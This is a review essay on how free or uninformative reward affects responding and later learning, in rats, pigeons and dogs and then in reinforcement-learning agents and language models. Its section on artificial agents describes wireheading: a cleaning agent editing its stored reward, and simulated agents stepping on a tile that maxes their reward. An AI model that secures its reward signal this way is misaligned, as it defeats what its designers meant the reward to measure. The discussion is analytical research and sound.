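Temporal-difference learning also doesn't easily explain why mice licked less in response to Qian's first odor, because the odor predicted water as well as before and should have kept its value. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* and found that licking followed the dopamine response to the odor rather than the odor's value. Even at the end of training, mice licked more on trials in which the odor produced more dopamine (an average correlation of 0.33). Variation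 in how strongly the mice smelled the odor could have produced a similar but weaker correlation. But dopamine bursts between trials, without any odor, also preceded increases in licking, although not in the group with announced water. Free reward may therefore reduce a response immediately by shrinking the dopamine burst that prompts it, before the animal has learned anything about the response.

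Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, propose that an animal divides how often food comes during a cue by how often it comes overall. Their account uses no prediction errors or trials. If food comes three times a minute during a tone and once a minute overall, the ratio is 3. If free food raises the overall rate to three a minute, the ratio is 1 and the tone carries no information about when to expect food. Eight rats that heard tones unrelated to food changed their responding by about the same amount during the tones as between them. Because the account uses rates, it avoids Hammond's problem of counting how many times an animal has not responded.

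Applying any of these theories to free reward and lever pressing requires assuming that a rat treats its own press as it would a tone. Unlike a tone, though, a press happens when the rat decides, and a rat that presses less also learns less about pressing. Qian and colleagues cite evidence that animals need dopamine in the prefrontal cortex to adapt when an action loses its effect, which gives some physiological support for connecting the theories to lever pressing. That evidence fits the persistent pressing of rats with prefrontal damage, but it doesn't show which calculation the dopamine serves.

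### Long training and habit

All of these learners should slow down eventually, but an animal with a habit may not, because the situation triggers its response whatever the consequences. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* traces the usual explanation to Thorndike's law of effect, in which rewards strengthen a response without the animal having to remember what the rewards were.

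Researchers usually test for habit by making the reward unattractive and seeing whether the animal still responds. According to Pérez and Dickinson, Adams found in 1982 that rats stopped adjusting to this change after extended training. Several laboratories replicated the result. Molinero and colleagues also cite animal studies, including one by Dickinson from 1998, in which long training made rats less sensitive to a change in contingency.

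Long training does not always produce habits. Rats that Jonkman and colleagues trained for 20 sessions on an interval schedule still adjusted their behavior when their food became unattractive. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many other studies found no habit after extensive training, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions for two foods. Tests of sensitivity to contingency and to reward value may also measure different things. Molinero and colleagues point out that some brain lesions make rats insensitive to contingency but not to the value of the reward.

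Evidence from people is weaker still. Molinero and colleagues ran three experiments with preregistered predictions. In the first, 50 students pressed keys for coins over three days. During training, each press had a 0.6 chance of a reward, and not pressing earned nothing. The students trained for 24 two-minute blocks with one shape on the screen and six with another. In the test, not pressing had a 0.9 chance of a reward, so each press reduced their expected earnings.

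The students had been pressing in about 90 percent of seconds. In the test, they pressed in 38 percent with the heavily trained shape and 36 percent with the other shape, and the data favored no effect of training by about seven to one. The other two experiments also found no effect of training.

This was a stringent test of habit, since students could resist the habit by not pressing a key, which people find easy to control. The contingency was also negative, so the experiment did not strictly test free reward. At zero contingency the students would have lost nothing by continuing to press, and a weak habit might have been detectable. Habits in people tend to appear when they have to act quickly. In a study by Hardwick and colleagues, people made more habitual errors when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare a response than when they had longer.

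Pérez and Dickinson explain the effect of long training without assuming that habit replaces knowledge. With practice, a rat presses so steadily that the number of presses barely varies from one period to the next. The rat can then no longer see food vary with pressing, so the correlation between them falls. Meanwhile, rewarded presses strengthen the habit. The total tendency to press is the sum of this habit and a part that depends on the correlation, and free food removes only the second part.

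Under their equations, the habit system adjusts until the total tendency to press matches how often presses are rewarded. Free water in Hammond's procedure does not change how often presses are rewarded, so when the correlation falls to zero, the habit should gradually strengthen until the total matches again. Pressing should therefore recover, but in Alcalá's rats it did not.

Other modelers hold that habits need no reward, because doing something makes an animal more likely to do it again. If each press closes a thousandth of the gap between a habit's present strength and its maximum, the habit will reach 10 percent of full strength after 100 presses, 63 percent after 1,000 and 99 percent after 5,000. Presses still strengthen the habit in the same way after food becomes free, so a strong habit helps to sustain itself until effort or a preferred activity interrupts it.

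*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) found that the more often people had made a choice in training, the stronger their habit was later. This kind of habit had little relation to the kind that researchers measure by changing the value of a reward. However, according to Molinero and colleagues, four days of training did not make Nebe's participants less sensitive to changes in contingency. *Hierarchical Action Control* suggests that what looks like a habit may be one step in a routine that the animal still chooses for its result. Rats that had learned two sequences of actions seemed insensitive to contingency when the experimenters looked at each action separately, but they performed a whole sequence less when the food it earned also came free.

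Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, explain why a learner might have habits at all. Their program consists of two neural networks. One learns a simple default way of behaving, and the other can override it. The program maximizes

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default + departure from the default)

where λ sets how much simplicity is worth. Programs trained this way learned new tasks faster than ordinary ones. In one simulation, the program learned to go to either of two places on instruction, but visited one more often. When Moskovitz and colleagues disabled the overriding network, it went to the familiar place whatever the instruction.

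The same principle suggests why useless pressing could last. Suppose a rat's default is to press in 90 percent of seconds, and overriding it would reduce this to 10 percent. The override would take about 2.5 bits of information each second, by the usual measure of how far two patterns of behavior differ. At zero contingency, if the effort of each press is equivalent to losing 0.002 pellets, the rat would save only 0.0016 pellets a second, so even a slight preference for simplicity would keep it pressing. Molinero's students stood to gain 0.24 rewards a second from the same change, 150 times as much if a reward was worth as much to them as a pellet is to a rat. On this account, they could have formed a habit and still overridden it easily. The rat's pressing should eventually fade too, because never pressing is as simple a default as always pressing, and experience will gradually shift the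 default toward whichever is slightly better for the rat.

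## Whether a history of free reward makes animals passive later

An animal that finds a lever useless might learn only that the lever doesn't work, or it might learn that nothing it does affects when food comes. If it learned the broader lesson, free reward would reduce the response it already makes and also slow its learning of new ways to earn food, even in a place where its actions worked.

### Shock without control

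The idea that animals learn such a lesson comes from experiments with electric shock. Silva (2016), in *Efeitos da história de exposição a estímulos apetitivos não contingentes*, describes the best-known one, which Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967. They divided 24 dogs into three groups. Two groups received 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart, in a compartment where they could move only their heads. Dogs in the escape group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the yoked group received the same shocks at the same moments as a partner in the escape group, but its presses had no effect. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

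A day later, each dog went into a box divided by a barrier. When a light went out, the dog had ten seconds to jump the barrier before a shock began, and jumping after that ended the shock. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to jump as well as the dogs that had received no shocks. The yoked dogs did not learn. Some never jumped, and those that did were no more likely to jump the next time.

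Comparing the escape and yoked groups isolates the effect of control, because each yoked animal receives the same shocks as its partner in the escape group. If the escape group does better than the yoked group, lack of control may have harmed the yoked animals, or control may have helped their partners. Distinguishing these explanations requires a third group that received no earlier shocks.

Maier and Seligman called the effect "learned helplessness". In 1976 they argued that an animal that has learned that relief does not depend on its actions has less reason to try anything and more trouble noticing later that an action works. Palese (1977) points out in *Acquisition of a discrete-trial-operant appetitive response in rats* that they expected this to apply to all kinds of outcomes, including food.

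Even with shock, the effect depends on the later task. Seligman and Beagley (1975), in *Learned helplessness in the rat*, found that uncontrollable shock made rats worse at learning to press a bar to escape when each escape took three presses, but not when it took fewer. When rats had to jump up to escape, those with no earlier shocks failed too.

Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation in 2016, in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. From decades of research on rat brains, they concluded that passivity is the unlearned reaction to prolonged aversive events. Such events strongly activate serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a region of the brainstem, and this activity suppresses escape. When an animal can end the shocks, its medial prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those neurons. The experience of control also protects the animal against later shocks that it cannot control.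 On this account, the dogs that could end the shocks had learned that they had control, while the passivity of the yoked dogs was unlearned.

The original theory predicts that free food will make animals passive, but the revised theory gives no reason to expect this, because free food is not aversive. In the free-pellet experiment, damage to part of the prefrontal cortex made rats press too much rather than too little when pellets became free.

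### Learned laziness

Engberg and colleagues reported the first counterpart with food in 1972. According to Silva, they divided 27 pigeons into three groups. For 35 sessions, one group earned grain by pressing a pedal, another received the same amount of grain free, and a third stayed out of the chamber. The experimenters then removed the pedal and repeatedly lit a key for eight seconds before delivering grain. The birds that had earned their grain took an average of 60 trials to begin pecking the key reliably, compared with 79 for the birds that had stayed out of the chamber and 121 for those that had received free grain. Engberg and colleagues called the delay "learned laziness".

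Pecking the lit key was an odd test of laziness, because the grain came whether or not the bird pecked. Pigeons peck at lights that signal food, so the experiment measured how quickly a bird learned that the light signaled food. A pigeon could have learned that its actions never matter and still have pecked.

Welker (1976), in *Acquisition of a free-operant-appetitive response in pigeons*, trained pigeons and then gave them a task in which they had to act to get food. According to Silva, 36 pigeons either earned grain by pecking, received it free at about the same average rate, or had just one session of free grain. A day after this training ended, Welker put a treadle in the chamber, and every press produced grain. The median time from the first press to the fiftieth was 13 minutes for birds that had earned grain, 14 for birds with one session of free grain and 29 for birds with many. The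 next 50 presses took 6, 9 and 7.5 minutes respectively, and the differences were not significant. In a second experiment, where each reward took three presses, the free-fed birds' delay was larger than in the first, but it again disappeared after the first 50 rewards.

Welker timed the birds from their first press, so the free-fed birds had already tried the treadle and received grain but were slow to press it again. Their delay looks more like the trouble noticing that an action works, which Maier and Seligman had predicted, than a lack of initiative. The birds would also have been slow if they kept returning to something else they had been doing when free grain came.

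Wheatley and colleagues made the food experiments more like the shock experiments by yoking the animals and testing them in a different chamber. Twelve rats lived in the first chamber for 15 days. Some earned pellets by licking a food dish, their yoked partners received pellets at the same moments, and the others received the same amount of food in one daily meal. All the rats then learned to press a lever in the second chamber. Wheatley and colleagues first reported that the yoked rats learned slowest, but in 1978 they corrected a statistical error and reported that these rats had not differed significantly from those fed once a day. The rats that had earned their food learned faster than both groups, so the experiment is better evidence that earning food speeds later learning than that free food slows it.

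In Palese's experiment with 24 rats, one group earned pellets by poking their heads into a tube, while two yoked groups received pellets at the same moments, either in the feeder or through a hole in the ceiling. The rats were then tested in a different chamber, with 80 trials a day for two days. On each trial, a lever appeared for up to ten seconds, and the rats could press it for a pellet. The rats that had earned pellets earlier pressed faster and on more trials than both yoked groups. But Palese had no group that received no pellets in the first phase, so this experiment also cannot show whether the yoked rats were unusually slow or the others unusually quick.

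Oakes and colleagues corrected this in 1982. They kept the pellets that fell from the ceiling but replaced the other yoked group with rats that spent as long in the chamber and got the same amount of food later in their home cages. Silva reports that among these 21 rats, the yoked group pressed the lever less than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. The dog experiment had the same pattern, although the yoked rats still learned to press.

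William Beatty and William Maki obtained the opposite result in 1979. They gave rats 1, 10 or 20 sessions of free pellets, about 50 pellets a session, in a chamber with a lever that did nothing. When pressing the lever began to produce food, all three groups learned faster than rats that had received no sessions. The rats with 20 sessions were faster than those with 1 or 10 at earning the last 50 of their 60 rewards, and were still faster two weeks later. Some of the advantage probably came from knowing the chamber. In a second experiment, though, rats given as many as 3,500 free pellets were not significantly slower than rats given a single session.

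Silva suggests that free pellets sometimes followed a press by accident, which would have taught the rats to press before the test began. The experiment also had no group that earned its food. But if a long history of free food generally made rats passive, the effect should have appeared after 3,500 pellets.

Seligman, Meyer and Testa dropped different amounts of free food through the roofs of rats' home cages and reported that some of the rats that got the most never learned to press a lever for food. Palese objects that the groups differed both in how much food they had received and in how long they had gone without control, so either difference could explain the result.

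### Competing acts

Periodic free food evokes pacing, circling and pecking. An animal that has done these things for weeks may keep doing them when it should be learning something new, and would then look lazy to an experimenter who counted only lever presses.

Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck tested this explanation of Engberg's result in 1974, in an experiment Silva describes in detail. Of their twelve pigeons, some had earned grain with a treadle, some had received it free, and the rest had done neither. The experimenters then lit a key before each delivery of grain. Only some of the treadle-trained birds still had the treadle. For the first 14 sessions, the grain came whether or not the birds pecked the key. For the next 21, pecking the lighted key canceled the delivery.

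| Earlier experience | Trials with a peck when grain came regardless | Trials with a peck when pecks canceled grain |
|---|---|---|
| Earned grain, treadle now absent | 100% | 41% |
| Earned grain, treadle still present | 85% | 52% |
| Free grain | 85% | 18% |
| Neither | 91% | 14% |

The percentages come from the last five sessions of each stage. The groups did not differ significantly in how soon they began to peck, though with about three birds in each, only a very large difference would have been detectable. When grain came whether or not the birds pecked, the free-fed birds pecked less than treadle-trained birds without a treadle, as Engberg and colleagues would have expected, but no less than treadle-trained birds that still had one. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that other acts had competed with pecking, and that earlier experience had not made the birds lazy or industrious. When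 pecks canceled the grain, the free-fed birds pecked on 18 percent of trials and so kept the grain on 82 percent, whereas treadle-trained birds with a treadle kept it on only 48 percent.

Caplan, in *Determinants of "Pre-Moral" Development in Pigeons*, also found that a history of free food had little effect on how pigeons learned to peck a key but made them less likely to keep pecking. If free food had made the pigeons slow learners, it would have affected their learning of the peck more than their persistence.

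Wessells (1974), in *An Experimental Analysis of Some Behavior-Environment Interactions in Autoshaping with Pigeons*, observed the competing acts directly. Gamzu and Williams had earlier given pigeons grain equally often whether a key was lit or dark. When grain later came only with the light, the birds pecked very little, even after 35 sessions. Wessells repeated the procedure with four birds. While the light and the grain were unrelated, three of them developed fixed movements other than pecking. When the light began to signal grain, it prompted versions of those movements instead of pecks. The birds had therefore learned about the light, but recording only pecks would not have shown this.

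In another experiment, Wessells tried to create the competition by giving some pigeons food only when they raised their heads. If head-raising blocked pecking, these birds should have pecked little after the light came to signal food. The results supported this when food followed every light, but probably not when it followed only some of them. Wessells concluded that competing acts, or features of the chamber that had come to control where the birds turned, could explain all the results, whereas learned laziness and attentional factors could not.

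Two findings with rats are harder to explain by competing acts. Palese's yoked rats learned equally slowly whether their pellets had come from the feeder or the ceiling. Waiting at the feeder would have been a useful habit for only one of the groups, so it cannot be the whole explanation. In Silva's own experiment, six yoked rats received free water and later had to press a lever for it. The rats whose behavior had varied most when free water came learned slowly, but those that had settled into a fixed routine did not, even though a fixed routine should have competed more with pressing. With so few rats, the result is only suggestive.

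### Surroundings that signal food

Another explanation is that free food teaches an animal to expect food in a certain place. Arthur Tomie proposed this for pigeons that are slow to peck a lighted key. On this account, the light adds little as a signal because the pigeons already expect food in the chamber.

The idea rests on a model by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, in which an animal learns from an outcome only to the extent that the outcome is unexpected. Let 1 stand for complete expectation of food, and suppose that each pairing closes a tenth of the gap between what the animal expects and what it gets. In a new chamber, a light gains 0.1 in expectation from its first pairing with food. If weeks of free food have already raised the expectation from the chamber alone to 0.6, the light gains only 0.04. The same reasoning could apply to a lever press.

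*A test of the Wagner-Rescorla model's prediction of no response decrement* (Brandon, 1984) tested the model with 26 pigeons. Free grain came twice a minute when a key was one color, once a minute when it was a second color, and never when it was a third. Brandon then delivered grain once a minute whatever the color, but stopped showing some of the birds the third color. According to the model, the chamber could gain strength as a signal only when grain arrived unexpectedly with the third color. Birds that no longer saw that color should therefore have kept pecking at the second, which still came with as much grain as before, but they stopped as quickly as the others.

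Brandon suggested that competing acts may be responsible after all. Periods without food normally extinguish the other movements that food prompts. If food comes all the time, those movements persist and interfere. The experiment counts against one formal version of Tomie's explanation. It concerned pecking at lights that birds already knew, not learning a new response.

Changing the chamber between training and testing is a more direct test. Palese pointed out that Welker had trained and tested the pigeons in the same chamber, so they might have linked that chamber with food that came regardless of what they did. The same objection applies to Engberg's pigeons, but much less to Oakes's rats, which were slow to press a lever even in a different chamber in another room.

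### Church's criticism of yoked designs

Russell Church identified a statistical problem with yoking in 1964. An animal that controls an outcome receives it in a pattern that suits its own sensitivity, while its yoked partner receives a pattern that suits the controlling animal. Averaging over many pairs does not remove this difference.

Suppose half the dogs are twice as sensitive to shock as the rest. When they have control, the sensitive dogs end each shock in 5 seconds, while the others take 10. If the harm from a shock is sensitivity multiplied by seconds, every dog with control suffers 10 units (2 × 5 or 1 × 10). The experimenter assigns yoked partners at random. A sensitive yoked dog suffers 10 units with a sensitive partner and 20 with a less sensitive one, while a less sensitive yoked dog suffers 5 or 10. The yoked dogs suffer 11.25 units on average, more than the dogs with control,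 even if control itself has no effect.

Food experiments usually give partners the same number of pellets, so the bias would have to come from when the pellets arrive. A rat that earns a pellet is awake and ready to eat it, whereas its partner may be grooming in a corner. The partner then learns less from the pellet about the chamber or the feeder, which could slow its later learning.

Comparison with the group that had no earlier exposure partly answers the objection. Church's bias makes yoked animals differ from their partners, but it cannot by itself make them perform worse than animals that were never in the first stage. The yoked dogs did much worse than unexposed dogs, and Oakes's yoked rats did worse than rats fed at home. The harm could still have come from badly timed outcomes rather than the lack of control. In the dog experiment, the difference between almost no learning and normal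 learning seems too large for mistimed shocks to explain. With food, the differences are small enough that the bias could account for a substantial part of them.

### How far the effect extends

Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in an appetitive discrete-trial T-maze discrimination test*, distinguished slow learning from passivity. The study used forty rats in four groups. One group earned 980 pellets by pressing a bar in a Skinner box, a yoked group received theirs at the same moments, a third found each session's pellets waiting in the food cup, and a fourth stayed in their cages and got extra chow. All the rats then ran a T-shaped maze in which they had to alternate left and right turns to find food. Before the maze test, a second experimenter changed the rats' identifying marks so that Job would not know which group each rat belonged to.

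The yoked rats took an average of 65.2 trials to make five correct choices in a row, compared with 52.9 for rats that had stayed in their cages and 41.2 for rats that had earned their pellets. Both differences from the yoked group were significant. The yoked rats were worse at discovering which turn would bring food, but they ran through the maze as fast as the others, so they did not lack initiative and no competing act held them up.

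The rats that had found their pellets waiting took 58.6 trials, which was not significantly better than the yoked group. Job argues that these rats had also been exposed to uncontrollable food about 30 times. But 23 of those were the daily meals that every group received, and the other seven seem too few to have had much effect, compared with 980 free pellets. Eating unearned food in the box may explain part of the delay, whether or not the food came at unpredictable moments.

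Silva summarizes a larger series of experiments that Job reported in 1988. In the first, 128 rats either earned pellets by pressing a lever or received them free, and then had to poke their noses into a hole for food. Free food slowed this learning only when the hole had been in the box during the free feeding and the lever was absent during the test. Under roughly the reverse conditions, free food made later learning faster. These results explain many of the earlier contradictions. A rat that has often investigated a hole without affecting its food has learned that the hole is irrelevant, and it must unlearn this when poking the hole starts to produce food.

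Palese describes evidence from Nicholas Mackintosh that such learning can be very specific. Rats that had experienced a signal and water at unrelated times were later slow to learn that the signal predicted water, and the same was true of a signal and shock. But rats learned at the normal rate if the signal had been unrelated to water and then came to predict shock, or the reverse. They had learned to ignore the signal as a predictor of one particular outcome rather than learning that events in general are unpredictable.

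Specific learning of this kind cannot explain the T-maze results, because the rats had never seen the maze. Experimenters in the 1970s also reported that free food slowed later learning to escape shock, and that uncontrollable shock slightly slowed later learning to work for food. Some of what animals learn from uncontrollable outcomes therefore seems to carry over to new situations.

With food, though, the carry-over is small. The yoked rats in the maze needed about 23 percent more trials than rats that had stayed in their cages, and Welker's pigeons caught up within 50 rewards. Job still found the delay in 6 of 10 yoked rats after a five-day break. Job put the proportion of animals affected in most shock studies close to that, at two thirds or more, but Job's rats were only slower to reach the standard, whereas most yoked dogs hardly learned at all. The effect of shock does not always last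 longer than that of food. Overmier and Seligman found in 1967 that the effect of a single shock session on dogs was gone after two days.

Free-fed animals also don't generally become inactive. Epstein and Skinner's pigeons, for example, resumed rapid pecking once the free food stopped. Free food can make an animal slower to learn a particular task, especially one that involves an object it has found useless, but there is no convincing evidence that free food produces the general passivity seen in the yoked dogs. This fits Maier and Seligman's revised account, in which prolonged exposure to something aversive causes the passivity.

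## What the findings suggest about artificial agents whose reward is fixed

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs much as experimenters train rats. The program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a number as its reward, and changes so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. If the reward stayed at its maximum whatever the agent did, the agent would be like a rat that gets food without working for it. Whether it would also become idle depends on its design, because animals slow down partly for reasons, such as tiredness and a full stomach, that may not apply to an artificial agent.

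### Wireheading and rats that pressed for brain stimulation

An agent might fix its own reward by wireheading, which means securing its reward signal directly without achieving what its designers wanted the signal to measure. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a hypothetical cleaning agent that receives more reward when it observes less dirt. If the agent could find and edit the place in its memory that stores the reward, it could set the reward to the maximum and leave the floor dirty.

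The word comes from experiments with electrodes in rats' brains. As *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* recounts, James Olds and Peter Milner found in the 1950s that rats kept returning to the part of a box where they had received electrical stimulation of certain brain regions. The rats also pressed a lever or turned a wheel to get the stimulation. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat work for stimulation around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, or about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test.

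These rats are a poor guide to fixed reward because they had to work for their stimulation. Their reward was unusual only in that they never seemed to get enough of it. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) trained mice to press a lever that activated their dopamine neurons with light. The mice pressed as much in the second hour as in the first, so they were not sated. But when presses no longer brought stimulation, they slowed down at once, more abruptly than animals working for food usually do. They also pressed less when they received stimulation only for not pressing. Rossi and colleagues cite an experiment by Witten and colleagues in which contingency degradation also reduced responding for stimulation of dopamine neurons.

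A rat whose stimulator ran by itself would therefore probably press less, though it might not stop. Rossi's mice took longer to give up pressing when stimulation could still come without it than when stimulation ended altogether. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes a "priming effect", in which free stimulation before a trial makes animals work harder to get more. Free pellets similarly revived lever pressing in Franks and Lattal's rats.

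Artificial agents can wirehead more completely than the rats did. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the rats to agents with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent raise the reward it observes. Ring and Orseau had shown that reinforcement-learning agents would choose to use it. The comparison fits how the reward is first obtained, since rat and program both have to act, but what happens next may differ. In simulations by Majha and colleagues, an agent in a grid could step on a tile that set its reward to the maximum from then on, wherever it went. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently stepped on it. After that, nothing they did affected their reward, whereas Valenstein and Beer's rat had to keep responding for 20 days.

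The simulated agent had no particular reason to become idle after reaching the tile. It normally lost a little reward by moving, but the tile replaced the whole reward signal, including that penalty, so moving and standing still then earned the same reward.

### What an agent would need in order to slow down or persist

An animal with nothing to gain by responding can still save effort by resting. An artificial agent has a similar reason to rest only if acting lowers its total reward. Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 1 and the work carries a penalty of 0.02. In training, working is worth 0.98 and idling is worth 0. If the designers then give the agent 1 whatever it does but still subtract the penalty for working, idling is better by 0.02. If they fix the total at 1, penalty included, working and idling are equally good.

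Satiation requires a reward that loses value as the agent gets more of it. Most reinforcement-learning programs add up their rewards, perhaps counting later ones for less, so a reward is worth just as much to an agent that has already had a thousand. Tomasik (2014) argues that a learner without diminishing returns or boredom may exploit a single source of reward until it dies of exhaustion. If the reward were kept at its maximum, such an agent couldn't get any more at the moment, but it wouldn't be satiated, because it would value the next reward as much as ever.

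Other activities can compete with a response only if they matter to the agent. A pigeon with free food can still scratch an itch, but an agent that values only its reward signal has no reason to do anything else. Language models may differ because developers train them first to predict human text and then with several kinds of feedback. This training may leave them with tendencies, such as following instructions, that do not depend on expecting a reward. If its reward were fixed, such a model might remain as active as before, though perhaps on different tasks.

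An agent can detect that its actions no longer affect its reward only if it keeps learning or can reason about its situation. A language model's responses depend on its weights, numbers that developers usually leave unchanged after training. Free reward cannot gradually change a model whose weights are fixed, as it changes a rat. But if people tell the model that its reward is fixed, and it treats this as true, it may change its behavior immediately. An agent that learns only from experience would first have to try doing nothing, as a rat does.

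Even an agent that keeps learning may retain its old behavior, because many learning algorithms update only when their predictions are wrong. In temporal-difference learning, a constant reward of 1 with a discount factor of 0.9 eventually brings the estimated value of every situation to 10. The prediction error is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and learning stops. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a similar effect in agents that plan using a learned model of the world. Once such an agent predicts its reward accurately, the errors that would change its desires disappear, so the first desire that predicted the reward well tends to stay. The agent might then keep pursuing what it learned to want in training, even if this no longer affected its reward.

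A model with unchanging weights can easily have habits, and fixing its reward would do nothing to weaken them.

An agent seeks information only if it is uncertain and would benefit from reducing that uncertainty. Programmers sometimes add a bonus for exploring to an agent's reward. If they fix the total reward, the bonus no longer matters, but if they fix only the rest of the reward, the agent will keep exploring. An agent without a bonus might also explore if it suspected that its reward could change, much as the simulated animal in Inglis's model rechecks places it knows.

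Accidental reinforcement requires an algorithm that strengthens whatever the agent was doing when a reward came. The simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, do this even when the reward is constant. Suppose an agent presses in 90 percent of seconds, rests in the others, and always gets the same reward. These methods make larger adjustments for rarer actions, so each rest moves the agent nine times as far toward resting as each press moves it toward pressing. Presses are nine times as common, so the movements cancel on average. Over a short period they may not cancel, and the agent's behavior can drift in either direction by chance. Many newer methods prevent this drift by comparing each reward with an average, because a constant reward never differs from its average.

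### A yoked experiment with language models

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applied the yoked design from the learned-helplessness experiments to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. This avoids Church's criticism of yoking because the partners start as identical copies of one model.

In each round of a simple text game, the model answered A or B twice. Schulz first trained it to answer B and then A. In the next stage, copies of the model with control over their reward received a reward 90 percent of the time after that sequence and 10 percent after any other. Each yoked copy received the same rewards as its partner with control, whatever it answered. Schulz also subtracted 0.2 from any copy's reward when its first answer was B, to represent the effort of pressing a panel.

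Across eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, and the yoked copies gave it in 634. The yoked copies most often answered A twice, in 2,369 rounds, compared with 23 for their partners.

The yoked copies had a reason to abandon the original sequence, B then A, because answering B carried a cost. Losing control of the reward gave them no reason to prefer another sequence, since their chance of a reward was the same whatever they answered. Schulz included the cost so that the yoked copies could show something like the dogs' decline in pressing. Answering A twice avoids the cost of B and keeps the final A, which had no cost. The yoked copies ended with A in at least 73 percent of rounds.

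The result supports the argument, here in a learner that cannot get full, that learners give up useless responses because they take effort. The evidence would be stronger if some yoked copies had played without the penalty for responding. All the copies also kept practicing a second game in which the correct first answer was A, which may have made them more likely to begin with A in both games.

The yoked copies' rewards varied from round to round, so the experiment does not show what a constant reward would do. The training method compared each round with seven others. If all eight had brought the same reward and no penalty, the copies would have had nothing to learn from.

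Schulz mainly asked whether control affects later learning. All the copies moved on to a version of the game with new answer symbols and several different target sequences. In all eight pairs, the copy that had previously had control improved faster than its yoked partner, by an average of 4.02% of a full reward. Both groups ended at about the same level.

Schulz added reference copies that had practiced only the second game and learned nothing from rewards, to test whether having control had helped the other copies or lacking it had harmed them. This comparison used eight separately trained starting models.

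| Comparison | Average difference in improvement, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with control minus yoked copies | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Copies with control minus reference copies | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked copies minus reference copies | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, so the difference came mostly from the benefit of having control. Wheatley's rats showed a similar pattern. But the yoked copies could still control their costs, and learning to do so may have offset some harm from the uninformative rewards.

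Much of the benefit may have come from practice. The copies with control had repeated one sequence many times, while their partners had not. When Schulz trained other copies on the same answers without the original rewards, they improved 3.35 points more than the reference copies, nearly as much as the copies with control.

A second experiment removed this difference. Schulz wrote all the answers in advance, so both copies in a pair trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards, with no penalties. One copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's followed answers picked at random. In all 16 pairs, the copy with consistent rewards learned a new task requiring three answers in a row faster, with an average lead of 8.67 percentage points early in training.

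Contingency therefore affected later learning even when it could not affect what the copies did at the time. But the experiment compared these copies only with each other, so it does not show whether the consistent rewards helped later learning or the random ones harmed it. It also did not test idleness, because the copies did not choose their answers.

### Random reward and constant reward

The best-known experiments with uninformative rewards used language models that solve math problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, as if by coin toss. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

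The training method, GRPO, has a model write several answers to each problem. Answers with rewards above the group's average become more likely, and those with rewards below it become less likely. When coin tosses decide the rewards, good and bad answers are equally likely to be reinforced, so one would expect the changes to cancel over time.

Shao and colleagues propose that the effects of random rewards do not cancel out because the training method, GRPO, limits how far one round of training can change the probability of each word or word fragment. The limit is proportional to the current probability. If it is 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, but a word with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Random rewards could therefore favor whatever the model already tends to do. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote computer code in 65 percent of its answers,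 although it could not run the code, and these answers were correct more often than the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 90 percent. When the experimenters removed the limit, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, by chance.

The effect of random reward is partly like superstition in pigeons. Reward unrelated to a learner's behavior strengthens something the learner already does, so the result depends on the learner. Free food brought out different actions in pigeons and chickens, and random reward did little for most models outside the Qwen family, or made them worse. But Skinner thought that chance selected each bird's action, while a bias in the training method would push every run in the same direction. The runs without the limit are closer to Skinner's explanation.

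Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards led Qwen to recall answers it had seen before, and found no meaningful improvement on newly generated calculation problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the explanation based on the limit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and describes it as unresolved. As evidence of memorization, it reports that Qwen could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, while a Llama model could reconstruct 3.8 percent.

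Memorization can't explain all the gains from random reward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to test versions of the model OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training. For one version, eight runs with random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5 percent. Most of this gain came from four runs that ended between 59 and 77.5 percent. Across 12 versions from the same stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, so random reward did not reliably improve the model.

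Mao and colleagues also gave two versions of the model identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version improved more on average, whichever version had written the answers. The effect therefore depended on the learner as well as on which answers happened to earn a reward. In another test, they replaced the problems with meaningless text. Some runs still greatly improved the model's arithmetic, but only when the text came with an instruction to solve a math problem. Mao and colleagues conclude that a prompt can elicit useful behavior, which random rewards then sometimes strengthen.

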